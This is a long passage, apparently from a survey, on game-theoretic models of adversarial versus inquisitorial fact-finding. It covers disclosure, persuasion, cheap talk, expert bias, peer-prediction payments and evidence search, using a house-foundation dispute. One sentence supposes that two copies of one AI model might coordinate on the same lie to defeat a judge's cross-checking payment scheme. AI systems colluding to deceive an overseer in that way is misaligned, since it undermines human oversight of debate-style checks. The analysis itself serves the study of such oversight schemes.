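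The threshold treats α as fixed while the correlation changes, but experts who gain access to each other's sources also become better informed. Suppose four archives each have a 50 per cent chance of containing proof. If two opposed advocates each search a different two, the judge errs in 12.5 per cent of cases. If both search all four, the error falls to about 3 per cent. With two advocates for the same side, it is about 3 per cent either way. By squared error, opponents do clearly worse than these allies when they divide the archives (0.063 against 0.029), but clearly better when both search all four (0.016 against 0.029). Sharing sources therefore helps opponents a great deal if both can search all four archives, but not if both search only the same two.

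These results matter most to someone who can choose the advisers, such as a government appointing a panel on environmental regulation. A court, by contrast, cannot replace the buyer in a dispute with a second seller. But even someone who picks the panel may not be able to choose the advisers' agendas and sources separately. Bhattacharya and colleagues observe that two industry lobbyists tend to use the same networks, and two environmental scientists the same journals. Replacing one of two lobbyists with a scientist creates a panel of opponents, which is best when their sources overlap, but it also reduces that overlap.

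### An experiment with private and correlated information

Block, Parker and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, tested in the laboratory whether the better procedure depends on what the parties know about each other's evidence. Guerra, Maraki and colleagues (2022) describe the design in *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems*. A "referee" had to decide between "Mr. Right", who ought to win, and "Mr. Wrong", who ought to lose. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled the facts and the referee only decided. In the inquisitorial version, the referee also controlled the facts, and the parties served only as interested witnesses.

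The experiment used two information structures. In both, Mr. Wrong had information that discredited his case. Mr. Right knew nothing about this information under the "private" structure, but had a clue to its content under the "correlated" one. The inquisitorial procedure revealed more of the hidden facts and led to more accurate decisions under the private structure, while the adversarial procedure did better on both counts under the correlated structure.

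The private structure corresponds to the worst case for opposed advocates in the two-state model. Mr. Wrong holds the only decisive evidence and will not volunteer it because it hurts his case, while Mr. Right has nothing to show. A referee who can ask questions has a chance of finding that evidence, so the first half of the result is what one would expect from the model.

"Correlated" has a slightly different meaning in the experiment than in the model, however. In the model, correlation raises the chance that both parties have the proof, and the party it favours can show it to the judge. In the experiment, Mr. Right had no proof of his own to show. A clue could help him only if he could use it to get the information out of Mr. Wrong, presumably by knowing what to ask. A link between the parties' evidence favours the adversarial procedure in both cases, but it works through disclosure in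 the model and probably through questioning in the experiment. The baselines also differ, since the experiment's investigating referee depends on interested witnesses and is a weaker source than the model's honest reporter.

Block and Parker tested Shin's theory on the cases from this experiment in which the decisive fact stayed hidden. Guerra and colleagues report that inquisitorial decisions were more accurate in those cases, contrary to the theory. The adversarial procedure's benefit under the correlated structure therefore seems to have come from revealing facts rather than from skill at interpreting silence.

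### Many pieces of evidence

A file often contains many items that support different conclusions, and each advocate picks those that suit him. Kobayashi and Froeb compare two ways of estimating the truth from such evidence. Their adversarial court relies on each side's most favourable item, while their inquisitorial court averages the whole sample.

A simple version shows why neither method is always more accurate. Ten builders estimate the cost of the repair. Their errors are independent and spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 units. Both parties have all ten estimates. The buyer shows the judge the highest, the seller shows the lowest, and the judge awards the midpoint. With n estimates, the variance of the midpoint around the true cost is 1/(2(n + 1)(n + 2)), and the variance of the average is 1/(12n). For ten estimates, these are 0.0038 and 0.0083, so the midpoint is more accurate than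 the average of all ten, even though each party chose the estimate that favoured it. Since no builder can be wrong by more than half a unit, the highest and lowest estimates confine the true cost to a narrow interval, and the other eight cannot narrow it further.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the ranking reverses and the average does better than the midpoint. The highest estimate may come from one builder who was badly wrong, and the midpoint gives his estimate half the weight, while the average gives it less. The table also covers the case where each party has five estimates the other has never seen.

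| Distribution of the builders' errors | Average of all ten | Midpoint, both parties have all ten | Midpoint, each party has five of his own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.0083 | 0.0038 | 0.0099 |
| Normal, with the same variance | 0.0083 | 0.0155 | 0.0186 |

The midpoint is less accurate when the parties have separate files, whichever distribution the errors follow. With uniform errors, it becomes less accurate than the average. The highest of the ten estimates may now be in the seller's file, and the seller will not disclose it. The same loss occurs in the two-state model, although here everyone knows that both parties have evidence.

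The midpoint's accuracy also depends on both parties having the same number of estimates to choose from. If the buyer had picked the highest of twenty uniform estimates and the seller the lowest of five, the award would be too high by 0.06 units on average. A judge could correct for this only if she knew how many estimates each party had chosen from.

Even when the judge has all the evidence, the parties may disagree about its meaning. In *Adversarial Decision Making*, Froeb and Ganglmair study a court that must choose between two models, each built by an interested party to explain the same data. A party who proposes a more extreme model is less likely to win but gains more from winning. They find that the court's decisions are biased towards the party with the less likely and more extreme interpretation. The bias disappears as the court gets more evidence, or as it gets better at telling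 which model is more likely to have generated the evidence.

### When the parties choose what to test

In the models above, the parties already have their evidence and decide what to show. A party may instead commission a test whose result no one knows in advance. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced the standard model of this, called *Bayesian persuasion*, in 2011. The party chooses the test, the judge knows which test it is, and the party cannot suppress the result.

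A single party who chooses the test has considerable power. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the foundation is cracked, and the judge will find for the buyer if that chance reaches 50 per cent. The buyer commissions a test that always detects a real crack but also reports a crack in two thirds of sound houses. After such a report the judge's belief is exactly 50 per cent, so she finds for the buyer. The buyer wins 80 per cent of cases, and the judge errs in 40 per cent of all cases. She would err just as often with no test, by always finding for the seller.

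Whether a second party helps depends on which tests he can choose. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica compare what competing parties reveal with what they would reveal if they colluded to maximise their total payoff. They show that competition never leaves the judge with less information than collusion, whatever the parties want, if and only if each party can always bring about by himself any feasible outcome that is more informative than what the others reveal. They call this condition *Blackwell-connectedness*, after the statistician David Blackwell, who defined one source as more informative than another if it is at least as useful for every possible decision.

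To prove this, suppose that competing parties reveal strictly less than they would if they colluded. Any of them could bring about the collusive outcome alone, and since none does, none would gain from it. Their total payoff must then be at least as high as under collusion. But colluding parties choose the outcome with the highest total payoff, so the two totals must be equal. Competition can therefore reduce information only when there is a tie.

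The condition holds in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017), where any party can correlate his test with the other parties' tests in any way he likes. This correlation lets a party add information in some cases and not in others. Suppose the buyer has commissioned an inspection that leaves the judge's belief in a crack at either 80 or 20 per cent. The seller wants the judge to learn more only when the belief is 80 per cent. If he can order a second look at the same measurements whenever the first inspector reports a crack, he can change the 80 per cent and leave the 20 per cent alone. If he has to order a separate inspection in advance, any informative result will shift the judge's belief in both cases. He then cannot produce some of the more informative outcomes, and the proof no longer works.

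The condition fails for the two drug companies from the discussion of disclosure, because neither can reveal anything about the other's drug. When they compete, they reveal nothing and together sell to 50 per cent of consumers. If they merged, they would reveal the results for both drugs, because they would then sell to 68 per cent. Competition therefore leaves consumers with less information. However, *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) shows that in similar contests, where each party can disclose only the quality of his own proposal, each discloses more as the number of competitors grows. Disclosure becomes complete only in the limit of infinitely many competitors.

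In *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders*, Fei Li and Peter Norman (2018) show by counterexample that adding a party can reduce what the judge learns if the parties cannot correlate their tests freely, if they move one after another, or if they choose their tests at random. Gentzkow and Kamenica's theorem therefore needs simultaneous moves and pure strategies as well as free correlation.

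Independent tests are much less of a problem when one party's gain is always the other's loss. Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, study this case and let each party choose any test whose errors are independent of those in the other's test. They find that for almost all zero-sum preferences, the judge learns the whole truth in every equilibrium. With two states, the only exception is when the parties do not care what the judge believes.

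For example, the seller can answer the buyer's 50 per cent test with an independent test that proves an existing crack one time in a hundred and otherwise finds nothing. When it finds nothing, the judge's belief drops from 50 to 49.7 per cent and the seller wins. The buyer now wins in only 0.4 per cent of cases, whereas a conclusive test would guarantee him 40 per cent. The seller can likewise guarantee himself 60 per cent, so in equilibrium each gets exactly his guaranteed share. Ravindran and Cui show that any outcome short of full revelation would give at least one party a profitable reply of this kind.

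This is consistent with the table at the start of the section, where opposed parties with independent evidence waste much of it, because the assumptions differ. In Ravindran and Cui's model, a conclusive test is always available and costs nothing, and the judge sees the result even if it hurts the party who ordered it. The parties in the table may have no conclusive evidence, and they can hide any they do have. The waste in the table comes from this concealment, which independence only makes harder to undo.

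Ravindran and Cui also find that their result can fail if each party has very few independent tests to choose from. Competition can then strictly reduce what the judge learns, even between exact opponents. A version of the result still holds if each party has a single imperfect test but can repeat it as often as he likes, as when a company chooses how many clinical trials to run. The result also largely holds if the parties begin with some private information, as a defence lawyer might about a client's guilt, so long as that information is not close to conclusive.

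### When each party knows only part of the truth

*Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) studies two parties who each see a different part of the state. Its example has two sellers and one buyer. Each seller knows whether his own product is good but can only guess at the other's, and the two qualities may be correlated. The buyer can buy from either seller or from neither, and she gains as much from a good product as she loses from a bad one. Each seller only wants to make the sale.

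If the buyer makes the best choice given what she hears, full revelation is an equilibrium only for some combinations of qualities. Suppose the products are two neighbouring houses, and each has a 50 per cent chance of a sound foundation, independently of the other. If both are sound, the buyer tosses a coin. When both sellers order conclusive tests, each sells in 37.5 per cent of cases. If one seller switches to a worthless test, the buyer's belief that his house is sound stays at 50 per cent, which is just enough for her to buy it whenever the other house is cracked. He then sells in 50 per cent of cases, so full revelation is not an equilibrium here.

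Now suppose the houses stand on the same ground, so that whether one is sound or cracked, the other has an 80 per cent chance of being the same. A seller with a conclusive test sells in 30 per cent of cases. If he switches to a worthless test and the neighbouring house is cracked, the buyer infers that his is probably cracked too and buys nothing. His best misleading test passes all the sound foundations and a quarter of the cracked ones, but with it he sells in only 20 per cent of cases. In the model with the same coin toss, full revelation is an equilibrium whenever a seller with a sound house expects the other to be sound with probability two thirds or more. Correlation deters a seller from using a misleading test here because his rival's test is also evidence about his own house.

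Teja and colleagues prove, as their main result, that a buyer who can commit to a policy before the sellers choose their tests can bring about full revelation for any combination of qualities and obtain her highest possible payoff. In the example with independent houses, she could promise to buy only a house that the evidence proves to be sound. A seller who chose a worthless test would then sell nothing. To keep the promise, she would have to turn down houses that, on the evidence, were at least as likely to be sound as not.

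## Claims the judge cannot verify

If the judge has only the parties' word to go on, she may learn no more from two well-informed opponents than from hearing nobody. Suppose the buyer and the seller both know whether the foundation was cracked, but neither can prove it, and the judge must find for one of them. Each party cares only about winning and can say anything, whether or not the foundation was cracked.

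Let d(m, n) be the probability that the judge finds for the buyer after the buyer says m and the seller says n. The buyer picks m to make d large, and the seller picks n to make it small. Because d depends only on what they say, they play the same zero-sum game whether the foundation was cracked or sound. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the game has a value, v. The buyer can choose his words, perhaps at random, so that he wins with probability at least v whatever the seller says. The seller can likewise hold the buyer's probability of winning to at most v. In equilibrium the buyer therefore wins with probability v whether the foundation was cracked or sound.

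If both states are equally likely, the judge's chance of error is 0.5 × (1 − v) + 0.5 × v, which is 50 per cent for any v. If one state was more likely from the start, she can do no better than ignore both parties and rule for the side that state favours. If the parties know only what the inspector wrote, the verdict is, by the same argument, unrelated to his finding.

A judge who sets an award is no better off. Suppose she awards her best estimate of the repair cost, and each party cares only about the average award. By the same argument, the average award is the same whatever the true cost, so her estimate is uncorrelated with the cost. But a correct estimate that varies must be correlated with what it estimates, so hers must be constant. Her mean squared error is therefore the same as it was before she heard the parties.

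The nearest published statement is in Ben-Porath and Lipman's *Implementation with partial provability* (2012), which uses a personal injury trial as an example and assumes that every party knows the state. If the parties' preferences do not vary with the state and nobody can present evidence, any procedure the judge designs has the same set of equilibria in every state. This is also true for parties who are not opposed, but they might play one equilibrium when the foundation is cracked and another when it is sound. Strict opposition rules that out, because every equilibrium of a zero-sum game has the same value.

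*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) has a similar result for AI systems in a zero-sum debate. The judge can always ignore the transcript, so the debate cannot raise her risk of error. When the debaters use their best strategies, she learns nothing new about the answer from the transcript, so the debate does not lower her risk either.

### Evidence split between the parties

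The zero-sum argument assumes that the parties share their evidence, but it also works if each hires his own inspector and the inspectors' errors are independent. If the verdict then depended on the house's condition, one party could gain by ignoring his inspector and always reporting as if the house were in one particular condition.

A judge can learn from claims he cannot verify if the parties' evidence is correlated in an unusual way. Suppose a buyer and a seller dispute whether a foundation is cracked, and a laboratory has tested it and sent them the result in code. The buyer received a letter, A or B, and the seller received the key, which says whether A or B means "cracked". Both keys are equally likely, so neither party knows anything about the foundation. If the judge asks the buyer for the letter and the seller for the key, neither can tell which answer would help him. Each does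 as well by telling the truth as by lying, so there is an equilibrium in which both tell the truth and the judge never errs.

If the parties show each other their evidence before the trial, both learn the result and the judge's chance of error goes back to 50 per cent. Exchanging verifiable documents before trial helps a judge who hears opponents, but here she cannot verify the claims, so she learns nothing from the parties if they exchange evidence.

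The equilibrium is fragile even without an exchange. If the buyer has even a slight hint about the key, he will report whichever letter is more likely to win. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) finds a similar weakness in games with two states and one speaker who wants the same thing in both. Some equilibria disappear once the speaker's preferences depend slightly on the state.

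When both parties have the same evidence, the judge can learn from their reports only if some other condition holds. The evidence may be verifiable, so that a party can show things in one state that he cannot show in the other. The judge may also be able to check part of what the parties say, such as a step in an engineer's calculation. Otherwise, the parties must want different things in different states, gain or lose money depending on whether their reports match, or be worse off for lying.

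### Experts with limited biases

An engineer who advises on a repair may want it to be somewhat more thorough than necessary, but only up to a point, so the award he prefers depends on the true cost. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel introduced the standard model of such an expert in 1982.

Suppose the repair may cost anything from 0 to 100 per cent of the house price, with every value equally likely. The engineer wants an award ten points above the true cost. If the judge believed any figure he gave, the engineer would overstate the cost by ten points. But he can credibly say whether the cost is above or below 30. The judge then awards the midpoint of that range, which is 65 if the cost is above 30 and 15 if it is below. At a true cost of 30, the engineer would like 40, which is equally far from both awards. He prefers 15 at any lower cost and 65 at any higher cost, so he has no reason to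 lie. His report reduces the mean squared error of the judge's estimate from 0.083 to 0.031, with costs measured as shares of the house price.

In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) study a decision maker who can consult two experts of this kind one after the other. She always gains from consulting both if they are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction. Even with opposite biases, no equilibrium reveals everything, though an extended debate in which the experts can offer rebuttals may bring out the whole truth.

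Like-minded experts are a problem when the second hears the first. Suppose a repair costs 40 and two engineers both want the judge to settle on 50. If the first says 45, the second will gladly confirm the exaggeration. An opponent who wants 30 would rather object.

Suppose the judge awards the first engineer's figure unless the second objects, in which case she cuts it by 20 points. If the first truthfully says 40, awards of 40 and 20 are equally far from the second's ideal, and he lets the figure stand. If the first exaggerates slightly and says 45, the second objects and the award is 25, which the first likes much less than 40. But if the first says 70, the second objects and the award is 50, exactly what the first wanted. One round of objections under this rule therefore does not stop an expert from exaggerating if he allows for the objection in advance.

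Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that the judge can do better when the dispute has more than one dimension. According to *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021), his paper and Krishna and Morgan's both showed that competing experts can reveal the full state even though their interests differ from the listener's.

Suppose the judge must decide how much the repair should cost and how many months it should take. The buyer's engineer wants too high a price and the seller's builder wants too long a schedule, but each is unbiased about the other question. The judge can ask the engineer about the time and the builder about the price, because neither gains by lying about the question he gets.

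If each expert is biased on both questions, the judge has to ask about combinations of price and time. In the standard version, each expert's loss grows with the squared distance between the decision and his ideal. His bias can be drawn as an arrow from the correct decision to the one he would like. A small step at right angles to the arrow brings him no closer to his ideal, so the judge lets his report move the decision only along that perpendicular. The other expert's report moves it in a different direction, and together the two reports determine the decision. This works whenever the two arrows are not parallel. It fails if the experts are exact opponents, because their arrows lie on the same line, and it always fails for the same reason if there is only one dimension.

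### Disagreement as proof of a lie

When both parties know the same fact, the judge can use one report to test the other. Suppose two engineers both want the award ten points too high, but now report at the same time. The judge awards the lower of their figures. If one engineer truthfully says 40, the other cannot raise the award by saying 45, and would lower it by saying 35. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, although both engineers are biased in the same direction. Krishna and Morgan's result does not apply, because neither engineer can wait for the other's figure and confirm it.

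The judge's rule makes sense because the engineers share their evidence, so if they contradict each other, at least one of them has lied. Since both want a higher award, she can reasonably suspect the one who gave the higher figure.

Honest reporting stops being an equilibrium if the engineers' measurements contain independent errors, however small the errors are compared with the bias. Suppose one engineer measures a cost of 40 and expects the other to measure 39, 40 or 41 with equal probability. Honest figures now differ two times in three, so a difference no longer proves that someone lied. The first engineer also has a reason to report 41, which raises the award by a point if the other reports 41 and changes nothing otherwise. The other engineer has the same incentive.

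In a 2004 paper, Battaglini found that full revelation is impossible when the experts are imperfectly informed, although the judge can come close to it when their errors are small. This is partly because a judge who wants honest answers may have to do without some of the available measurements. In the dispute over price and time, she can trust the builder about the price. But if the engineer has also measured the cost, she cannot combine his measurement with the builder's, because the engineer would inflate his.

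### Paying parties according to each other's reports

If the judge can also make payments, independent errors are less of an obstacle. In the 1980s, Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed that in auctions where what one bidder knows helps predict what the others know, the seller can get bidders to reveal their information by making each bidder's payment depend on the other bids.

The same idea works when a buyer and a seller each have their own house inspector, who is right four times in five. Each party reports what their inspector found, and neither can prove it. The judge pays each party $8,000 if the two reports match and fines each $17,000 if they differ.

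| | The other inspector found a crack | The other inspector found none |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if one's own inspector found a crack | 68% | 32% |
| Probability if one's own inspector found none | 32% | 68% |
| Payment for reporting a crack | +$8,000 | −$17,000 |
| Payment for reporting none | −$17,000 | +$8,000 |

If the other party is honest, an honest party expects to receive 0.68 × $8,000 − 0.32 × $17,000, which is zero. A liar expects 0.32 × $8,000 − 0.68 × $17,000, a loss of $9,000. Suppose the full damages are $20,000 and the judge awards a share equal to the probability of a crack. By lying, the buyer can raise that probability from 6 to 50 per cent or from 50 to 94 per cent, depending on the other report. Either way, he gains about $8,800 in damages, less than the $9,000 he expects to lose. The judge therefore learns both findings, and on average the payments cost the court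 nothing.

The scheme requires the judge to stick to it. When the reports differ, she must fine each party $17,000 even though she believes both told the truth. Honest parties face this fine in 32 per cent of cases, so they must also be able to pay it and willing to take the risk. Weaker correlation makes the payments larger. If the inspectors are right only 60 per cent of the time, the judge has to pay more than $46,000 for a match and fine each party more than $50,000 for a mismatch, in a dispute over $20,000.

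The parties can also collude. They could toss a coin before the trial to decide whether both report "cracked" or both report "sound", whatever their inspectors found. Each would then collect $8,000 every time, and neither would lose on the average award. They may not need an agreement. If the seller expects the buyer to say "cracked" in every case, he does better to say it too than to pay the fine. Two copies of one model might settle on the same lie more easily than two litigants would.

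When both parties share the same evidence, their honest reports match, so the judge can threaten any fine for conflicting reports without punishing an honest pair. In *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, Emons and Fluet mention a rule under which the judge awards the reported amount if both parties report the same one and punishes both for perjury if they differ. They leave this rule out of their model because courts rarely prosecute perjury and slanted testimony is common.

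The fines make an honest equilibrium possible, but Ben-Porath and Lipman's argument also implies that they cannot remove the dishonest ones. The parties can say the same things in every state, so "both say cracked" is an equilibrium whether or not there is a crack. To rule out the dishonest equilibria, the judge needs some evidence that differs between states.

Given such evidence, Ben-Porath and Lipman show that a judge who can impose large payments can get the right decision in every equilibrium with as few as two parties, as long as certain quantities in the problem are bounded. She imposes the payments only if somebody departs from equilibrium. The result holds even if the parties can forge evidence, provided that forgery has at least a small cost. Kartik and Tercieux, in *Implementation with Evidence*, similarly find that evidence can be useful even if it can be faked, as long as the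 cost of producing it differs between states. In some settings, a small preference for honesty can play the same role.

### When exaggeration costs money

A judge who makes no payments can also benefit when lying is costly. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) points out that when lying costs nothing, the judge can always ignore one of the parties, so adding a party is not guaranteed to help. When lying is costly, a party whom the judge ignores would bear that cost for no gain. He therefore tells the truth, which gives the judge a reason to listen to him.

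In Emons and Fluet's model, both parties know the true damages, x, and the judge can require a party to testify. Testifying has a fixed cost, c. Exaggerating by e costs a further e²/2, because an expert witness charges more the further he departs from the truth. Amounts here are in units of $10,000.

If the judge hears only the buyer, the buyer overstates the damages by exactly one unit, or $10,000. The judge expects this and subtracts $10,000 from whatever he claims, so every extra dollar he claims still adds a dollar to the award. Once he has exaggerated by e units, another dollar of exaggeration costs him e dollars, so he stops when e is 1. He spends $5,000 on the exaggeration, and the judge awards the true amount anyway. Telling the truth would save him the $5,000 but lower his award by $10,000, because she would subtract that from an honest figure too. He would exaggerate by the same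 amount if the judge believed whatever he said.

If the judge hears both parties at the same time, the buyer overstates the damages by half a unit, the seller understates them by half a unit, and the judge takes the average. The parties' shared knowledge restrains them. In equilibrium the two reports differ by exactly one unit, so if the gap is any other size, the judge knows that someone has departed from the expected report. She assumes that only one party did, and that it was equally likely to be either. An extra dollar of exaggeration therefore moves the award by only 50 cents, and each party stops at half a unit. Together they spend $2,500 on distortion, half as much as the buyer spent alone.

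The verdict is equally accurate with one party or two, because the judge learns the true amount either way. Adding the second party only makes the first party's testimony less wasteful, and the judge must weigh this saving against the second party's fixed cost. In the table, W is the loss from deciding without any testimony. It equals the weight the judge puts on accuracy times the variance of her initial estimate.

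| The judge hears | Exaggeration by each party | Cost of exaggeration | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither party | None | 0 | W |
| One party | 1 | 0.5 | c + 0.5 |
| Both at the same time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2c + 0.25 |
| Both in turn, in the truthful equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 2c |

When the parties testify at the same time, the judge should choose as follows:

- If c is at most 0.25, she should hear both parties when W is at least 2c + 0.25, and otherwise neither.
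- If c is above 0.25, she should hear one party when W is at least c + 0.5, and otherwise neither.

With a fixed cost of $1,000 per party, for example, hearing both parties costs $4,500 and hearing one costs $6,000. With a fixed cost of $4,000 per party, hearing one is cheaper, at $9,000 compared with $10,500 for both.

A judge who can commit to leaving some reports unread can reduce the waste further. If W is 0.25 and the fixed cost is negligible, she should request both reports but read them only half the time. Each party then exaggerates by a quarter of a unit instead of half a unit, and the total loss falls from $2,500 to $1,875.

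Emons and Fluet assume that the judge knows how much it costs the parties to exaggerate. They conjecture that hearing both parties would be even more attractive if she did not know this, and a simple variation supports the conjecture. Suppose exaggeration costs half as much as the judge thinks. A buyer who testifies alone then overstates the damages by $20,000, but the judge subtracts only $10,000, so the award is $10,000 too high. If both parties testify and both have this lower cost, the buyer overstates the damages by $10,000 and the seller understates them by $10,000, so the average is still correct. If only the buyer has the lower cost, he overstates by $10,000 and the seller understates by $5,000, so the award is $2,500 too high. Hearing a second party therefore protects the judge from misjudging how easy it is to lie, but less well when lying is easier for one side, for example because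 it has better experts.

When the parties testify in turn, exaggeration can disappear. If the buyer goes first and overstates the damages, the seller responds by understating them. The judge then concludes that the buyer is the one who lied and awards the amount that the seller's report implies. Since the buyer gains nothing by overstating, he tells the truth, and so does the seller. But Emons and Fluet note that the equilibrium in which each side exaggerates by half a unit still exists here, so it is unclear why the parties would settle on the truthful one.

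The result for simultaneous testimony also depends on which equilibrium is chosen. Emons and Fluet select the one with the least exaggeration, and they must assume what the judge believes when the two reports do not fit together. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari 2021) studies a similar game between two opposed parties with the same private information, in which bigger lies also cost more. Vaccari finds that fully revealing equilibria exist but are not plausible. If this finding applies to courts, a judge who hears costly exaggerations from both sides learns less than the judge in Emons and Fluet's model.

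The saving from joint testimony also depends on the judge's power to make both parties testify. In Emons and Fluet's 2020 article, where each party decides whether to testify, the two never both do so.

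## Gathering evidence and cross-examining the other side

In most of the models so far, each party's chance of having evidence is fixed. Shin, for example, sets it before comparing the two procedures. In practice, somebody has to find the photographs, pay the engineer and read the files, and will do so only if it is worth the trouble. A second party may therefore change how hard the first searches, as well as what he discloses.

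### Why two advocates can cost less than one investigator

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) consider a decision maker who hires people to search for evidence on both sides of a question. They have no stake of their own, and she cannot see how hard they work. She can make their pay depend on her decision, but not on the evidence they bring.

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from the article. Suppose an old photograph of the crack would favour the buyer, and a receipt for reinforcing the foundation would favour the seller. The court awards the buyer his full claim if only the photograph turns up, nothing if only the receipt does, and half if neither does or if both do and cancel out. Each search costs $1,000 in effort and succeeds 30 per cent of the time, independently of the other.

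If the court hires one investigator for both searches, it has to pay him a bonus only when the award is not half, because he could get an award of half by doing nothing. One search earns him the bonus in 30 per cent of cases. A second search earns it in the 21 per cent of cases where only that search succeeds, but loses it in the 9 per cent where both succeed, because the two findings cancel out. The second search therefore raises his chance of a bonus by only 12 percentage points, and the bonus must be about $8,333 to make that search worth $1,000 of effort. An investigator who does both searches earns the bonus in 42 per cent of cases, so the court pays $3,500 on average for $2,000 of work.

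Now suppose the court hires two advocates and pays one only if the buyer gets everything and the other only if the buyer gets nothing. Each earns his bonus in 21 per cent of cases if he searches and never if he does not. A bonus of $4,762 is enough to make him search, and the court pays each advocate $1,000 on average. An advocate also loses his bonus when the other side's evidence cancels his own, but he does not have to look for that evidence himself.

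If each search costs K and succeeds with probability x, one investigator costs the court 2K(1 − x)/(1 − 2x) on average, and two advocates cost 2K.

| Chance that each search succeeds | Average pay, one investigator | Average pay, two advocates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,250 | $2,000 |
| 30% | $3,500 | $2,000 |
| 40% | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| 50% or more | No bonus is large enough | $2,000 |

In this example, the problem would disappear if the court could pay for each item of evidence. One investigator who received $3,333 per item would do both searches for $2,000 on average. A doctoral thesis, *Essays on communication games with multiple informants*, extends the analysis to pay that depends on the information provided, and argues that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents, especially when they act as advocates.

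If investigators can hide what they find, a single investigator who finds both items will show only one and collect his bonus. The court then awards everything or nothing in the 9 per cent of cases where it should have awarded half. Being able to hide evidence also makes the second search more attractive, so a bonus of $4,762 would be enough and the average payment would fall to about $2,430, but the court's decisions would be worse. The two advocates in the example have nothing to hide, because each looks only for evidence that helps his own side. If the buyer's advocate could also come across the receipt, he would hide it, and the judge would see it only if the seller's advocate had found it too.

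### When a second party weakens the first one's search

Litigants already have a stake in the verdict, and the court usually cannot set their rewards. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) studies such experts, who pay for their own search and can hide what they find. The paper shows that adding an expert, whether opposed or like-minded, can leave the decision maker worse off because each expert then searches less. She may therefore prefer to hear a single biased expert even when an opposed one is available.

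The two-state model can illustrate the mechanism if the judge awards damages of up to $20,000 in proportion to the probability of a crack. If she hears only the buyer and expects him to find conclusive proof 70 per cent of the time, she puts the probability of a crack at 23 per cent when he is silent. Proof of a crack raises this to 100 per cent, so the proof is worth 77 per cent of the $20,000 to him.

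If the seller also searches and finds proof just as often, the judge puts the chance of a crack at 50 per cent when neither side presents any. Proof of a crack is then worth only half the damages to the buyer, so he has less reason to look for it.

Kartik and colleagues give a general version of this argument. An expert gains from searching only when he finds something favourable and discloses it. After disclosing it, he expects the other expert's messages to leave the judge's belief unchanged on average. If he had failed to find it, the judge would have been too sceptical of his silence, and the other expert's messages would have partly corrected her mistake. The first expert therefore loses less by not searching when the judge learns more from the other expert.

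Suppose the parties search separately, and finding proof with probability x costs a party $5,500x², or $8,000x² if evidence is harder to find. The table shows how hard they search when each does what is best for himself and the judge correctly anticipates it.

| The judge hears | Chance of finding proof, cheaper search | Mean squared error | Chance of finding proof, costlier search | Mean squared error |
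|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer alone | 70% | 0.116 | 39% | 0.190 |
| The buyer and the seller | 45% each | 0.136 | 31% each | 0.172 |
| Two parties on the buyer's side | 40% each | 0.132 | 29% each | 0.166 |

When search is easier, the judge does best with the buyer alone. If both opponents searched as much as the buyer does alone, the mean squared error would be only 0.075, so the judge does worse with two opponents only because they search less. When search is more difficult, the buyer would search little even by himself, and the judge benefits from having a second party.

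Xu and Suen (2012), in *Investment in Concealable Information*, find a similar pattern when evidence is fallible and hiding it is penalised. In their example, the evidence is right 90 per cent of the time. The decision maker does better with two opposed parties than with one when search costs are very low, because both parties search fully and two fallible signals are better than one. Two are also better when search costs are very high, but one is better when they are intermediate. Xu and Suen also find that two parties on the same side search less than two opponents, as in the table.

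Raising the penalty for hiding evidence can lead a party to search less and hide more of what he finds. Suppose the evidence is right 90 per cent of the time and search takes fairly little effort. By Xu and Suen's formulas for a single party, a penalty of 15 per cent of the stake then leads him to search until he is certain to find evidence, and to disclose all of it. At a penalty of 25 per cent, he finds evidence only 60 per cent of the time and hides 80 per cent of what is unfavourable. He searches less because he gains less from hiding evidence. The judge then has less reason to be suspicious of his silence, which makes hiding evidence more attractive again.

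In the extreme case, a party who must reveal everything does not search. Evidence cannot change the judge's belief on average, so the buyer would expect $10,000 whether he searched or not. When a court makes the parties exchange their evidence before trial, the exchange helps the judge if the evidence already exists. But if the parties still have to find it and the award is proportional to her belief, the exchange removes their reason to look.

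### Comparing the two procedures when evidence must be found

An all-or-nothing verdict gives the parties a stronger reason to search for evidence. Kim (2014), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition*, compares an inquisitorial procedure, in which the judge searches for herself, with an adversarial one, in which she relies on advocates. Kim finds that the advocates search harder than the judge would, and that their silence also informs her. But the adversarial procedure has what Kim calls a communication problem, and when this is severe enough, the inquisitorial procedure is more accurate.

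An advocate might search harder because he can gain more from finding evidence. Suppose the only evidence is the inspector's report from the first example, which raises the judge's chance of a correct verdict from 50 to 80 per cent. The report favours the buyer half the time, so if he bears the burden of proof, finding it raises his chance of winning from 0 to 50 per cent. He gains 50 percentage points, compared with the judge's 30, because a favourable report wins him the case even if it is wrong.

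Suppose winning is worth $20,000 to the buyer, a correct verdict is worth the same to the judge, and a search that finds the report with probability x costs $10,000x². The buyer would then find the report half the time, and the judge 30 per cent of the time. The verdict is wrong in 35 per cent of cases if the buyer searches and in 41 per cent if the judge does. Concealment does no harm here, because the seller wins whether the buyer hides an unfavourable report or finds no report at all.

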